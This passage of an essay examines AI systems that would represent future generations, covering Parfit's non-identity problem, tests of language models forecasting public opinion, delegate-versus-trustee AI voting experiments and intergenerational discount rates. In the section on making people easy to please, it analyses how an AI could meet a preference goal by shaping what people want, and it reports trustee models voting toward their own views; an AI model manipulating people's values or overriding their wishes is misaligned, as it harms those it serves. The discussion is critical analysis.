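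Parfit was not satisfied with arguments of this form. He discusses a 14-year-old girl whose friends tell her that it would be better for "her child" if she waited to become a mother. Waiting would mean having a different child, although the phrase sounds as if it refers to the same one. He compares this with a general who always makes his the winning side, but only by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. An AI instructed to make the residents of 2126 as well off as possible per person could similarly succeed by changing who those residents are. A policy that led to only 1 billion people, each with a welfare of 95, would beat both policies in the example.

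The role also doesn't settle whether there should be 8 billion or 12 billion people. The average resident is better off under conservation (90 against 70), but the total across all residents is higher under depletion (840 against 720). Dennis sets population changes aside, but his standard would also have to address them. If the inheritance must be equally useful per person, 12 billion people need 50% more than 8 billion.

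An AI that represents whoever lives in 2126 may also have no one to represent. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, allow that we may owe duties to types of person, provided that there will be future people, but they ask whom we would have treated unjustly if nobody came to exist. Such an AI could object to a poisoned aquifer, but it would have trouble objecting to human extinction on behalf of the people it represents. An AI that followed the total view would object to extinction very strongly.

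### Guaranteeing enough

Another reply changes what counts as harm. We usually say that an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On the threshold account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends, we can also harm people by bringing them into existence below a level that everyone ought to reach, even if they could not have existed in a better state. The usual proposal is to set the threshold at basic needs, which suits a trustee better than a delegate. Zwarthoed's list of these needs includes clean water, fresh air and nutritious food.

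Parfit doubted that rights could fully explain what can be wrong with choices that decide who is born. A man whose mother had been 14 when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit thought that such a person could waive any right to a better start. Defenders of rights reply that someone can be glad of the result and still have been wronged. In one of their examples, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race, and the plane then crashes. Smith is lucky, but the agent still treated Smith unjustly. This seems right, but the cases are not quite parallel because Smith already existed when the agent refused.

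For the two populations, the AI's judgment depends on where the threshold is set. If it is 60, the AI has no objection to either policy. If it is 80, depletion harms all 12 billion people. A threshold based on basic needs would probably be fairly low, so the AI would usually accept depletion. But a threshold does make the AI consider how welfare is distributed. Suppose the welfare level of 70 under depletion is an average, with 9 billion people at 85 and 3 billion at 25. The total and average are unchanged, but with a threshold of 50 the AI would now object on behalf of the 3 billion.

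The threshold gives no reason to oppose a milder kind of depletion, also from Parfit, in which later people are better off than we are but much worse off than other people could have been. He thinks no plausible theory of rights would entitle them to more, but that there is still an objection to the policy. This limit may be an advantage for an AI with real power. Its designers could instruct it to protect a minimum without first deciding how many people there should be, and could leave that question to politics.

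### The people of 2100 and the people of 2500

Future people also compete with one another. In Parfit's example, depletion benefits people for two centuries, so most of those who gain from it, like those who lose, have not been born yet. An AI that represented only people living in 2100 might ask today's landowners to pump less groundwater, but not object if people in 2100 used all that was left. The more generations the AI represents, the less water each can use. For the 3,000 acre-feet under the 100 acres in the Denver Basin to last from 2026 until 2500, people could pump only about 6.3 acre-feet a year, well below the 10 that even the county's rule allows. For the water to last 3,000 years, they could pump only 1 acre-foot a year.

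If the AI counted everyone equally and didn't give later welfare less weight, it would almost always favor people in the distant future, whose circumstances it can predict least well. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate of 10^14 future people if humanity stays on Earth, or 10,000 for each person alive now. If 10 billion people are alive in 2100, they will make up 0.01% of the people the AI represents. Some democratic theorists would instead give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö thinks this idea fits democracy well if the purpose of democracy is to add up interests. To apply it, the AI would need to know whether the people of 2500 will depend on the aquifer or have some cheaper source of water.

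A threshold does not settle the conflict when some people must fall below it. In this example, people need a welfare of 50 to meet their basic needs:

| Policy | 10 million people in 2100 | 6 million people in 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Pump faster | 55 | 30 |
| Pump slower | 45 | 45 |

An AI that maximized the number of people with enough would choose faster pumping, because 10 million people would reach 50, while no one would with slower pumping. An AI that minimized the total shortfall would choose slower pumping, because the shortfall would be 80 million instead of 120 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes both rules because they can sacrifice the worst-off people to help others who are less badly off. It describes a third rule, which gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. That rule would also favor slower pumping here, although enough small benefits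 to better-off people could still outweigh the claims of the worst off.

One AI could probably serve both groups where their interests coincide, such as in keeping the aquifer clean. Where more water for one group means less for the other, it would have to judge between its clients. The county could instead appoint one AI for 2100 and another for 2500 and let the commissioners hear both. Zwarthoed wants any institution for future generations to deal openly with competing views of what they need, and separate representatives would help with that. But the commissioners, who are alive today, would then do the judging. Zwarthoed notes that citizens who elect representatives for the future may pick whichever party asks the least of them, and the commissioners could do the same.

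Protecting the people of 2500 also means restricting those of 2100, who will have their own views on how to use the water. In *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, Rose (2016) argues that full self-determination for future generations is impossible, because earlier generations will always affect them. He recommends "reflective paternalism". An AI representative would put this into practice. It speaks for people not yet born at the time of a decision, so by 2126 it would no longer represent the household whose water it had protected for a century, and it would have to argue against letting that household pump too much.

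## Can an AI predict what future people will want?

An AI representative can predict that a household in El Paso County will need drinking water in 2126 without knowing who will live there, because the need follows from human biology. People in 2126 will also want to be healthy and to have a climate stable enough to farm and build in. It is much harder to predict which materials they will want, because people value most materials for their uses, and a better substitute may be found. Their tastes and values are the least certain.

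A need can outlast demand for the material that meets it, as a forecast about coal shows. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that if Britain's coal output, about 84 million tons in 1861, kept growing by 3.5% a year, it would reach 2,607 million tons by 1961. He thought the mines could never supply that much, and concluded that expensive coal would hold back Britain's growth within a century. He considered petroleum as a substitute but thought the supply too limited. In 1961 Britain mined about 190 million tons, less than in 1913, because oil was replacing coal and engines and furnaces used less fuel for the same work. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. An AI that had persuaded the Victorians to save coal for people today would have correctly predicted that we would want warm houses but misjudged which fuel we would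 use to heat them.

Groundwater is a material in this sense. If recycling wastewater becomes cheap enough, the residents of 2126 may not need the Denver Basin for drinking water.

Values can also change quickly. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from France that resembles the choice between a full aquifer and a richer town. In 2010, 46.5% of French people agreed that the environment's future got too much attention and that prices and jobs got too little. By 2020, only 17.4% agreed. An AI that relied on the 2010 survey would have misjudged what French people thought ten years later.

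### Predicting living people

The best evidence on whether an AI could forecast tastes and values comes from studies that use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to predict how living people answer surveys. These predictions can be good for whole countries. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, gave four models facts about 125 countries and asked them to estimate how willing people in each country thought others were to pay toward climate action. The predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, roughly as good as standard statistical models, though the errors were larger for poorer countries where fewer people are online.

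Models are much worse at predicting individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", models that answer as a particular person after reading detailed data about them. The personal detail added very little. Across 164 outcomes, the twins scored 0.748, where 1 would be a perfect match, and twins given only basic demographic facts scored 0.746. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which reviews this work, puts the score at 0.734 for a model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers.

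A model can look accurate just by predicting how people usually answer. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), predictions for 133 questions had a correlation of 0.77 with the average human answer. But a baseline beat the language models on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where most models stayed close to the typical answer no matter whom they were supposed to imitate.

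This matters less than it might seem for an AI representative, because it speaks for whoever lives in the county in 2126 and so needs to predict how opinion is spread across the population rather than individual residents' views. The form of the decision may matter more. *Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found significant inconsistencies when voters had to express complex preferences, but fewer in simple majority votes. A choice among groundwater, houses, roads and savings is closer to the complex ballots.

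### Predicting change

A model that predicts the views of today's population well could still be useless for 2126 if it cannot predict how views change. Saha's team tested this with 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. Each pair came from the same question, asked in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. Six models predicted the distribution of answers in each year. Where opinion had shifted at least moderately, a model's predictions for both years resembled the results from only one of them in 80% to 87% of cases. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but one model gave similar predictions for both years.

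The models' accuracy varied by topic and region. When opinion shifted strongly, they got the direction right in 82% to 94% of cases on family and life priorities, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality. In one of the two surveys that Saha and colleagues used, the models got both years right for 35% of large shifts in Western countries, but for an average of 16% in the Middle East and North Africa and in South and Southeast Asia. An AI representative for Colorado would have one of the easier populations to predict.

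Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found much the same with four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They placed 40 countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. The models put most countries near their latest position. But when the prompt named no year, the survey that best matched a model's answer was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured 45% to 68% of the movement. Six countries had reversed course, and the four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases.

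These were all questions about the past, which the models could have read about. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, came closer to forecasting. They trained models on how 28 social groups in China and 23 in the United States had answered earlier surveys, then had the models predict the groups' answers to the next one. Their method improved on untrained models by up to 31% on familiar questions and 34% on new ones. However, the next survey was only about six years away, and to predict American answers in 2017 the system used a list of important events from 2012 to 2016, whereas no list of the intervening events would be available for a prediction about 2126.

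Larger models may do better. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, found that models generally simulate opinion better as developers train them with more computing power, although general ability said little about how well a model simulated people in Pakistan and Myanmar. Forecasting improved more slowly. Given the answers that individual Americans had provided since 1986, the best model predicted their answers in 2019 with 65% accuracy. The trend implied that another five points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power, and that accuracy would never pass about 77%. I would not put much weight on that ceiling, 

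because none of the models had more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Ziems's team caution that the trend may not hold for current reasoning models.

Even these forecasts start from decades of answers by the same person. An AI that represents living people depends on such data. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose AI proxies that would vote on behalf of people who own shares through mutual funds. Each proxy would estimate

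P(yes | x, p)

which is the probability that an investor would support proposal p, given x, the preferences that the investor has stated. The fund would collect x at the start, update it regularly, and check the estimates against real votes. For a resident of 2126, x is empty, and no real vote will be available for a century. The AI would have to start from people alive now and work out how their successors will differ, which is the part that language models do badly.

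### Judging what is good for people

An AI could judge what would be good for people instead of forecasting what they would choose. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in simulated votes on American policy. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary voters with varied backgrounds. The proposals covered ten contested topics, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. Each proposal had an opposing version, to check whether the wording affected the vote.

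Four models voted on behalf of each person. As delegates, they predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they scored how well off the person would be after a yes or a no, from 0 to 100, and voted for the higher total. One version scored six five-year periods and gave later ones less weight. A simpler version used two scores:

U = w × short-term score + (1 − w) × long-term score

Here w is the weight on the short term. One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored a yes vote 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. The weighted totals are equal when w is 0.5, so the trustee votes yes, against her predicted wishes, whenever the long term counts for more.

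On the five topics where experts agree, trustees that gave most weight to the long term generally moved closer to the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, whose answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording. On contested topics, the trustees moved toward the answers the model gave when it had no voter to represent.

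| Votes on contested topics that matched the model's own view | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

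On the five expert topics, the models' own views already matched the experts' in 39 of the 40 cases listed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the trustees agreed with experts because they reasoned well about each voter's long-term good or because they relied on their own views. Fulay and colleagues also point out that a language model wrote the biographies, so the results cannot be checked against real people's votes or welfare. Developers have since replaced all four models, but this may not have solved the problem, since the larger model in each pair changed its votes more between the two roles.

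For the aquifer, this suggests that a trustee could help with questions such as whether contaminated water harms health. But people disagree about whether a richer town is worth a half-empty aquifer. On that question, the trustee might present its own view as the residents' long-term interest, and Maria couldn't object because she isn't real.

### Testing forecasts on the past

Researchers could check an AI's long-range forecasts by giving it only what people knew at some past date and comparing its predictions with what happened. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) explain in *Time Machine Experiments* that asking a modern model to forget everything after 1930 does not work reliably, because later knowledge leaks into its answers. The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text.

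Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a language model on books, newspapers, patents and other English texts published before 1931. They then measured its surprisal, or how improbable it rated a text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. But some later information had slipped into the training text, and the model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a smaller model with an earlier cutoff and a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 for detecting such leaks.

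A model's surprise at later events is weak evidence of how well it can predict what people will want. A model trained on text up to 1930 might assign a very low probability to a report of a moon landing and still predict correctly that people in 1969 would want secure jobs and healthy children. Old text is also an imperfect guide to what people wanted at the time, because it comes from those who wrote and published. Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to a model trained on such text does not establish what people in that period believed.

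Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to test predictions of moral change directly. They trained models on text from each of nine centuries, the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for people of the time. An AI then learned from one century after another and was scored on how well it matched the values of later ones. It could either adopt the values of the latest century it had seen or extend the trend from earlier centuries. With one training method, the better way of extending the trend scored 29.5, against 23.3 for adopting the latest values. With another method, adopting the latest values scored 31.7, against 30.1 for extending the trend. The researchers call these results exploratory. They built all the historical models from Llama 3, which had already learned how history turned out, and they concede that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent.

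A more useful test would be to ask a model with no knowledge of anything after 1930 how people today would answer survey questions, and compare its predictions with the guess that answers would not change. Failure would be strong evidence against relying on such forecasts, but success would be weaker evidence in their favor, because the test would cover only one century and the next may bring different kinds of change.

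### Making people easy to please

So far the wants of 2126 have been treated as a fact that an AI could get right or wrong. 

Future people's preferences depend partly on what people do now. Children who grow up beside a full aquifer may come to value it, but they may not regret its loss if they grow up with a pipeline and a richer town instead.

Suppose that 80% of the residents of 2126 would approve of conservation if the county conserved the water, and 70% would approve of fast pumping if the county pumped it. An AI delegate could defend either policy with an accurate forecast. If its goal were to satisfy as many residents as possible, it would recommend conservation. But if a century of school lessons and advertising in praise of growth would raise approval of pumping to 95%, it would do best by recommending both the pumping and the campaign, which would leave the residents with less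 water even though its forecast came true.

An AI could also shape people's values without any campaign. Qiu's team cite evidence that writing with an opinionated language model changes people's views. Models learn from people alive today, so they may reinforce present values and contribute to lock-in, a state in which one set of values is very hard to reverse. Models also tend to underestimate change, which adds to this risk. If an AI wrongly predicts that people in 2126 will think much as we do, and the county builds its schools and water system to suit that prediction, those choices may make it come true.

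One test in *ProgressGym* simulates this loop. The AI learns from a model that stands in for people, and that model then learns from the AI's output. Qiu and colleagues can measure the AI's influence by comparing the result with what happened in later centuries. Nobody could make that comparison for an AI representing future generations, because the only future anyone could observe would include the AI's influence.

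Satisfying future preferences is a bad goal for an AI that can also change them, since it could meet that goal by changing what people want, without making their lives better. But the objection does not rule out all AI influence on preferences. Parents, teachers and advertisers also shape later preferences, and nobody could raise children without doing so.

### Interests and open options

One reply is that the AI should protect people's interests rather than their preferences. Advertising might make residents content with a dry aquifer, but they would still need the same amount of drinking water. This approach deals with the worst cases, and it relies on the wants that are easiest to predict.

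The coal example shows that even interests can be hard to list. A representative in 1865 would probably have included warmth and clean water, but few people then would have thought of a stable climate, which burning the coal would damage. Basic interests also leave many choices open. If a pipeline would supply enough clean water, the residents' need to drink gives no reason to prefer the aquifer. To choose between them, the AI would need a fuller account of what makes a life go well, and the trustees in Fulay's experiment drifted toward their own views on contested questions of that kind.

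Another reply is that the AI should keep options open, so that later people can decide for themselves. The county can pump the water later if it waits, but it cannot put the water back once people have used it. Suppose an acre-foot is worth $900 to builders today, and that in 20 years the county will know whether cheap recycling has arrived. If it has, the household of 2126 will not need the groundwater, and builders can use it then, when it will be worth $600 to them because of the delay. If it has not, the water will be worth $2,000 to the household. With even odds, and with later dollars counting the same as present ones, waiting is worth

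0.5 × $600 + 0.5 × $2,000 = $1,300

Waiting is better than pumping now, and also better than promising never to pump, which is worth only $1,000. It remains better than pumping now as long as the chance of cheap recycling is below about 79%, so the AI needs only a rough estimate of that chance. The AI also gains nothing by persuading people to like pipelines, if the $2,000 reflects the cost of replacing the water and not how much people say they want it.

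Keeping one option open usually closes others. Families who would have lived in the new houses during those 20 years permanently lose that chance, and later people lose the options that money from faster pumping would have given them. The county also cannot wait forever, because then no generation would ever use the water. In the example, waiting makes sense because the county expects to learn whether recycling works, and that reason disappears once it knows.

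The AI also has to estimate how much each option is worth. For drinking water, it can start with the cost of a pipeline or a recycling plant. It has no such figure for an open prairie that new houses would cover. The prairie's value to the residents of 2126 depends largely on whether they will care about it, which the AI would again have to predict.

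## How much should a gain or loss to future people count today?

Even if an AI could predict exactly what an acre-foot of groundwater would be worth to a household in 2126, it would still need a discount rate to work out how much that water should count today. The water would count for about seven times as much at a rate of 1% a year as at 3%. Many governments choose their rates with the help of a formula that goes back to a 1928 theory of saving by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician.

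### The Ramsey formula

People give two main reasons for counting a later dollar less than one today. Some think later welfare matters less simply because it is later, which is pure time preference. Others point out that later people will probably be richer, and that an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The formula adds the two together:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, and g is the yearly growth in the average person's consumption. η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

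To derive the formula, suppose that an extra dollar does good in proportion to 1/C^η, where C is a person's consumption. After t years of growth, consumption is (1 + g)^t times as high, so an extra dollar does only 1/(1 + g)^(ηt) as much good as it does now. Pure time preference reduces its weight further, by a factor of 1/(1 + δ)^t. Together these give

weight of a dollar in year t = 1 / [(1 + δ) × (1 + g)^η]^t

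For small rates, the expression in square brackets is approximately 1 + δ + ηg, or 1 plus the discount rate. If consumption grows by 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years. An extra dollar then does half as much good as one today if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

Growth is a forecast, while δ is an ethical judgment about how much later people's welfare matters. η is partly ethical too, because it reflects how strongly a society objects to inequality. Someone who chooses a high η gives priority to poorer people, whenever they live.

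### Stern and Nordhaus

These values became famous through a dispute about climate change. In a review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus preferred a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of about 2%, which gives 5.5%. The table moves from Stern's values to Nordhaus's one step at a time.

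| Values | Discount rate | What a loss of $1 million in 100 years counts as today |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Raise δ to 1.5% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Also raise η to 2 | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Also raise g to 2% (Nordhaus's) | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Most of the gap comes from the ethical values, because Nordhaus's growth forecast alone would have raised Stern's rate only to 2.1%. Economists also quote lower rates for Nordhaus. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives his long-term rate as 4.5%, which follows from his δ and η if growth is 1.5%. At that rate, the loss counts as about $12,000.

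Stern reasoned about what people owe to later generations, whereas Nordhaus chose values that matched the returns people earn on investments. A good argument for Nordhaus's method is that if $4,700 would grow to $1 million in a century, someone who spends $10,000 today to prevent a $1 million loss then could have done more for future people by investing the money. But as with the proceeds from groundwater, future people benefit only if somebody sets the money aside and every generation in between leaves it alone.

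### What experts recommend

In 2014, Drupp and colleagues asked economists who had published on discounting what they would advise for public projects with effects more than a century away. Of those who replied, 185 gave figures.

| Question | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 8% |
| Loss of value with wealth (η) | 0 | 1 | 1.35 | 5 |
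| Growth (g) | −2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Recommended discount rate | 0% | 2% | 2.27% | 10% |

At the extremes, a $1 million loss in 100 years would count as either $1 million or $73 today. But 92% of the economists were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%, and more than three quarters accepted 2%, at which the loss counts as about $138,000. Few simply applied the formula. Their own values for δ, η and g implied an average rate of 3.48%, well above what they recommended. Many mentioned uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature in their comments, and those who did recommended lower rates.

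Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. The philosophers' average recommendation was also 2.27%, and all but one accepted 2%, although their median δ was zero. Only 15 of the 29 gave any figures, so the match may be partly luck. Some respondents in both groups doubted that experts should choose the rate, and one philosopher wanted politicians and the public to debate it.

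### What governments use

Governments already decide how much losses to future people count when they choose a discount rate. Britain changed its rate this year. Since 2003, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, had used 3.5% for effects up to 30 years away, 3% for those between 30 and 75 years away, and 2.5% after that. The 3.5% consisted of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (with η at 1) and 1% for the risk of catastrophe.

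Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended new values to the Treasury in June. They kept δ at 0.5%, raised η to 1.25, cut expected growth to 1.5%, and subtracted half a percentage point for the chance of a rare economic disaster, which gave 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields, surveys and other countries' rates, they settled on 2%. They then added 1% for risk, because most public projects bring the largest benefits when society is doing well. Their schedule starts at 3% and falls to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75. Under it, £1 million in 100 years would count as about £78,000 today, compared with about £51,000 under the old schedule.

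The University of York (2026) reported that the government confirmed the cut to 3% in its autumn budget and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full. A lower discount rate gives more weight to later costs as well as later benefits. An opposition member of Parliament asked how the cut would affect the cost of Britain's agreement to pay Mauritius for 99 years over the Chagos Islands. According to UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), the government replied that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money and that only the calculation of their present value had changed. If Britain paid exactly that amount every year, cutting the rate from a constant 3.5% to a constant 3% would raise the present value from about £2.8 billion to £3.2 billion.

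American rates have moved the other way. In 2023 the White House budget office issued guidance that used a 2% rate for judging regulations. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the office rescinded this guidance in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, whose standard rates are 3% and 7%. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) then restored guidance from 1992 that uses a standard rate of 7% for federal programs. The Environmental Protection Agency has since stopped using 2% in a tool that estimates the benefits of cleaner air, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

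At 2%, $1 million in 100 years counts as $138,000 today, but at 7% it counts as only $1,150. With η at 1, expected annual growth would have to rise by five percentage points to justify moving from 2% to 7%, and no forecast rose by nearly that much. The 7% figure comes from what private investments earn before tax, so officials chose a method closer to Nordhaus's when they returned to it. The choice of rate also affects policy for people alive now. Nesje and colleagues note that New York State raised its estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide from $40 to $125 when it used 2% instead of 3%.

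### Does later welfare matter less?

Ramsey included pure time preference in his theory but called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend his objection with a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two in a hundred. They think you should clearly save the two if nothing else depends on the choice. If people in a hundred years are richer, an extra dollar will matter less to them, but their wealth won't make torture hurt less.

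Even a small δ has large effects over long periods. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, one person's suffering today counts as much as the same suffering for about four people in 100 years, or about 1,700 people in 500 years. At the British 0.5%, it still counts as much as the same suffering for about 12 people in 500 years.

Some economists would nevertheless base δ on people's actual preferences, but these are hard to determine. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, discusses a survey by Shane Frederick in which 64% of people said that a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad. But when Frederick asked how many lives a program would have to save in 100 years to match one that saved 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a δ of about 1.2% a year. Frederick worried that asking people to make this comparison could itself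 suggest to them that later lives should count for less.

Living people may be entitled to decide how impatient to be with their own money, but the losses from a high rate of pure time preference (δ) fall on future people, who can't be surveyed.

### Would we have to save almost everything?

The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Kenneth Arrow gave the strongest argument against setting δ at zero. Suppose each dollar one generation gives up brings a small benefit to every later generation, forever. If later benefits count in full, they add up without limit, so that generation should keep giving until it has almost nothing left. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek compare someone who always invests and never spends to a miser who grows "fabulously rich while living in abject poverty".

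A simple model shows how much people today could be required to save. Suppose all income comes from wealth, which always earns 4% a year. The Ramsey formula then implies that consumption should grow by (4% − δ)/η a year. Wealth has to grow at the same rate to pay for this, so the share of income to save is that growth rate divided by 4%.

| | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1% | 98% | 49% | 33% |
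| δ = 1.5% | 63% | 31% | 21% |

In one model, Stern's ethical values imply that people should save 98% of their income, which no society would accept. The model overstates this figure because it leaves out wages and new technology, which make later people richer even if nobody saves more. Raising η from 1 to 3 in the same model cuts required saving to a third of income without increasing pure time preference (δ stays at 0.1%), because a high η counts against sacrifices that poorer people make for richer ones.

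Allowing for the risk of extinction makes much less difference. Stern's δ of 0.1% is an assumed yearly chance that humanity will die out, leaving nobody to receive the later benefits. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century, so the discount hardly reduces how much we should save for people living then. If the whole 1% in Britain's old rate had represented this risk, the chance of survival would have been only about 37%. Freeman and Groom think the old rate overstated the danger of society's collapse. Beard and Kaczmarek explain that the discount should include only risks that the decision does not affect. Otherwise, a policy that made extinction more likely would also reduce the weight given to the future it endangered.

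A better reply is that morality may not require people to do whatever would produce the most good. Greaves and colleagues accept that you need not ruin your clothes by wading into a pond to fetch a child's football, although you must wade in if the child is drowning. They argue that people must choose the action with the best effects when it does much more good than the alternatives and the extra personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Saving 98% of one's income is too great a sacrifice to be required on this view. Such a limit protects the present generation without treating later suffering as less important, though somebody still has to decide where the limit lies.

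Others accept that we owe more to people who are closer to us. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whom Beard and Kaczmarek discuss, argues that the world's present population may care more about the next generation than about later ones because the next generation are our children and later generations are more distant relatives. Mogensen concedes that on this view distance in the family tree matters, rather than time itself.

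Lloyd goes further, arguing that being closer in time always strengthens some duties. In his example, someone can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 people in 70 years. Many people Lloyd has talked to would stop the first, which implies that they discount lives by at least about 0.26% a year. These conversations are weak evidence. Even Lloyd thinks the weight given to later people should never fall below some minimum.

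Limits on sacrifice and special duties concern what living people owe. An AI that speaks for the residents of 2126 has no reason to apply them, just as a lawyer does not reduce a client's claim because the other side has children to support. The commissioners who hear the AI may well apply them, so a consultant could show the costs and benefits for each period without discounting them. Freeman and Groom recommend that British officials do this for projects that affect several generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately. A bidder or market maker could not leave the question open, because it has to produce a single price.

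### If later people are much richer

At 1.5% growth a year, the average person in 2126 would consume about 4.4 times as much as today. If AI raised growth to 5%, they would consume about 131 times as much. With a δ of 0.5% and an η of 1.25, a loss of $1 million in 100 years would count as about $96,000 today at 1.5% growth, but only about $1,500 at 5%. Taken literally, the formula implies that we should save less for later people the more we expect AI to enrich them.

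This is reasonable up to a point, since it would be odd to ask a poor family today to go without so that a millionaire in 2126 could have slightly more. But anyone who discounts later wealth heavily for this reason should also favor large transfers from rich to poor today. Stern and a colleague made this argument against Nordhaus. If η is 3, an extra dollar does 125 times as much good for a person with a fifth as much money as someone richer. Transferring money from the richer person to the poorer one would then be worthwhile even if more than 99% of it were lost.

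We also can't infer much from average growth about the poorest people of 2126. Parfit objected that some future people may be no better off than we are, and that it is unfair to discount their losses because their contemporaries are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries should be the ones to help. Perhaps they should, but an AI representing the poor people of 2126 could not assume that they will help.

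The forecast may also be wrong. With η at 1 and no pure time preference, a dollar for people who are certain to be ten times richer than we are counts as 10 cents. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that they will instead be half as rich as we are. A dollar would count as $2 in that case, so its expected weight is

0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $2 = $0.29

A small chance of a poor future therefore almost triples the weight. Freeman and Groom recommend a lower rate, starting at 1.5%, for projects that would help most in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics. Advanced AI could make later people poorer or richer, so a representative should consider the whole range of outcomes, not just the most likely one.

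Growth also gives no reason to use up things that money cannot replace. Suppose a wild river has no substitute, and what people would pay to keep it rises in step with their income. Its value then grows by g each year. With η at 1, the discount for growing wealth is also g, so the two cancel however fast the economy grows, and only δ is left to discount the river's future value.

To account for this, Freeman and Groom recommend raising the estimated value of scarce things over time instead of giving environmental projects a separate discount rate. If an acre-foot of groundwater is worth $1,000 now and its value rises by 2% a year, it will be worth about $7,200 in a century. At a discount rate of 3%, that counts as $377 today, compared with $52 if the value stays at $1,000. But if recycling water becomes cheap, the value may not rise at all. The AI would have to forecast substitutes, which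 Jevons got wrong for coal.

### What better forecasts could settle

Better forecasts could narrow the disagreement about growth, the risk of extinction, the chance of a poor future and the value of scarce things. They could also help set η, since how much extra consumption improves people's lives is partly a question of fact. Beard and Kaczmarek think η should measure only this effect, and that concern for equality belongs in δ. Forecasts can greatly change how much a future loss counts today. For example, with a δ of 0.5% and an η of 1.25, a loss of $1 million in 100 years counts as about $607,000 if consumption does not grow, but only about $16,000 if it grows by 3% a year.

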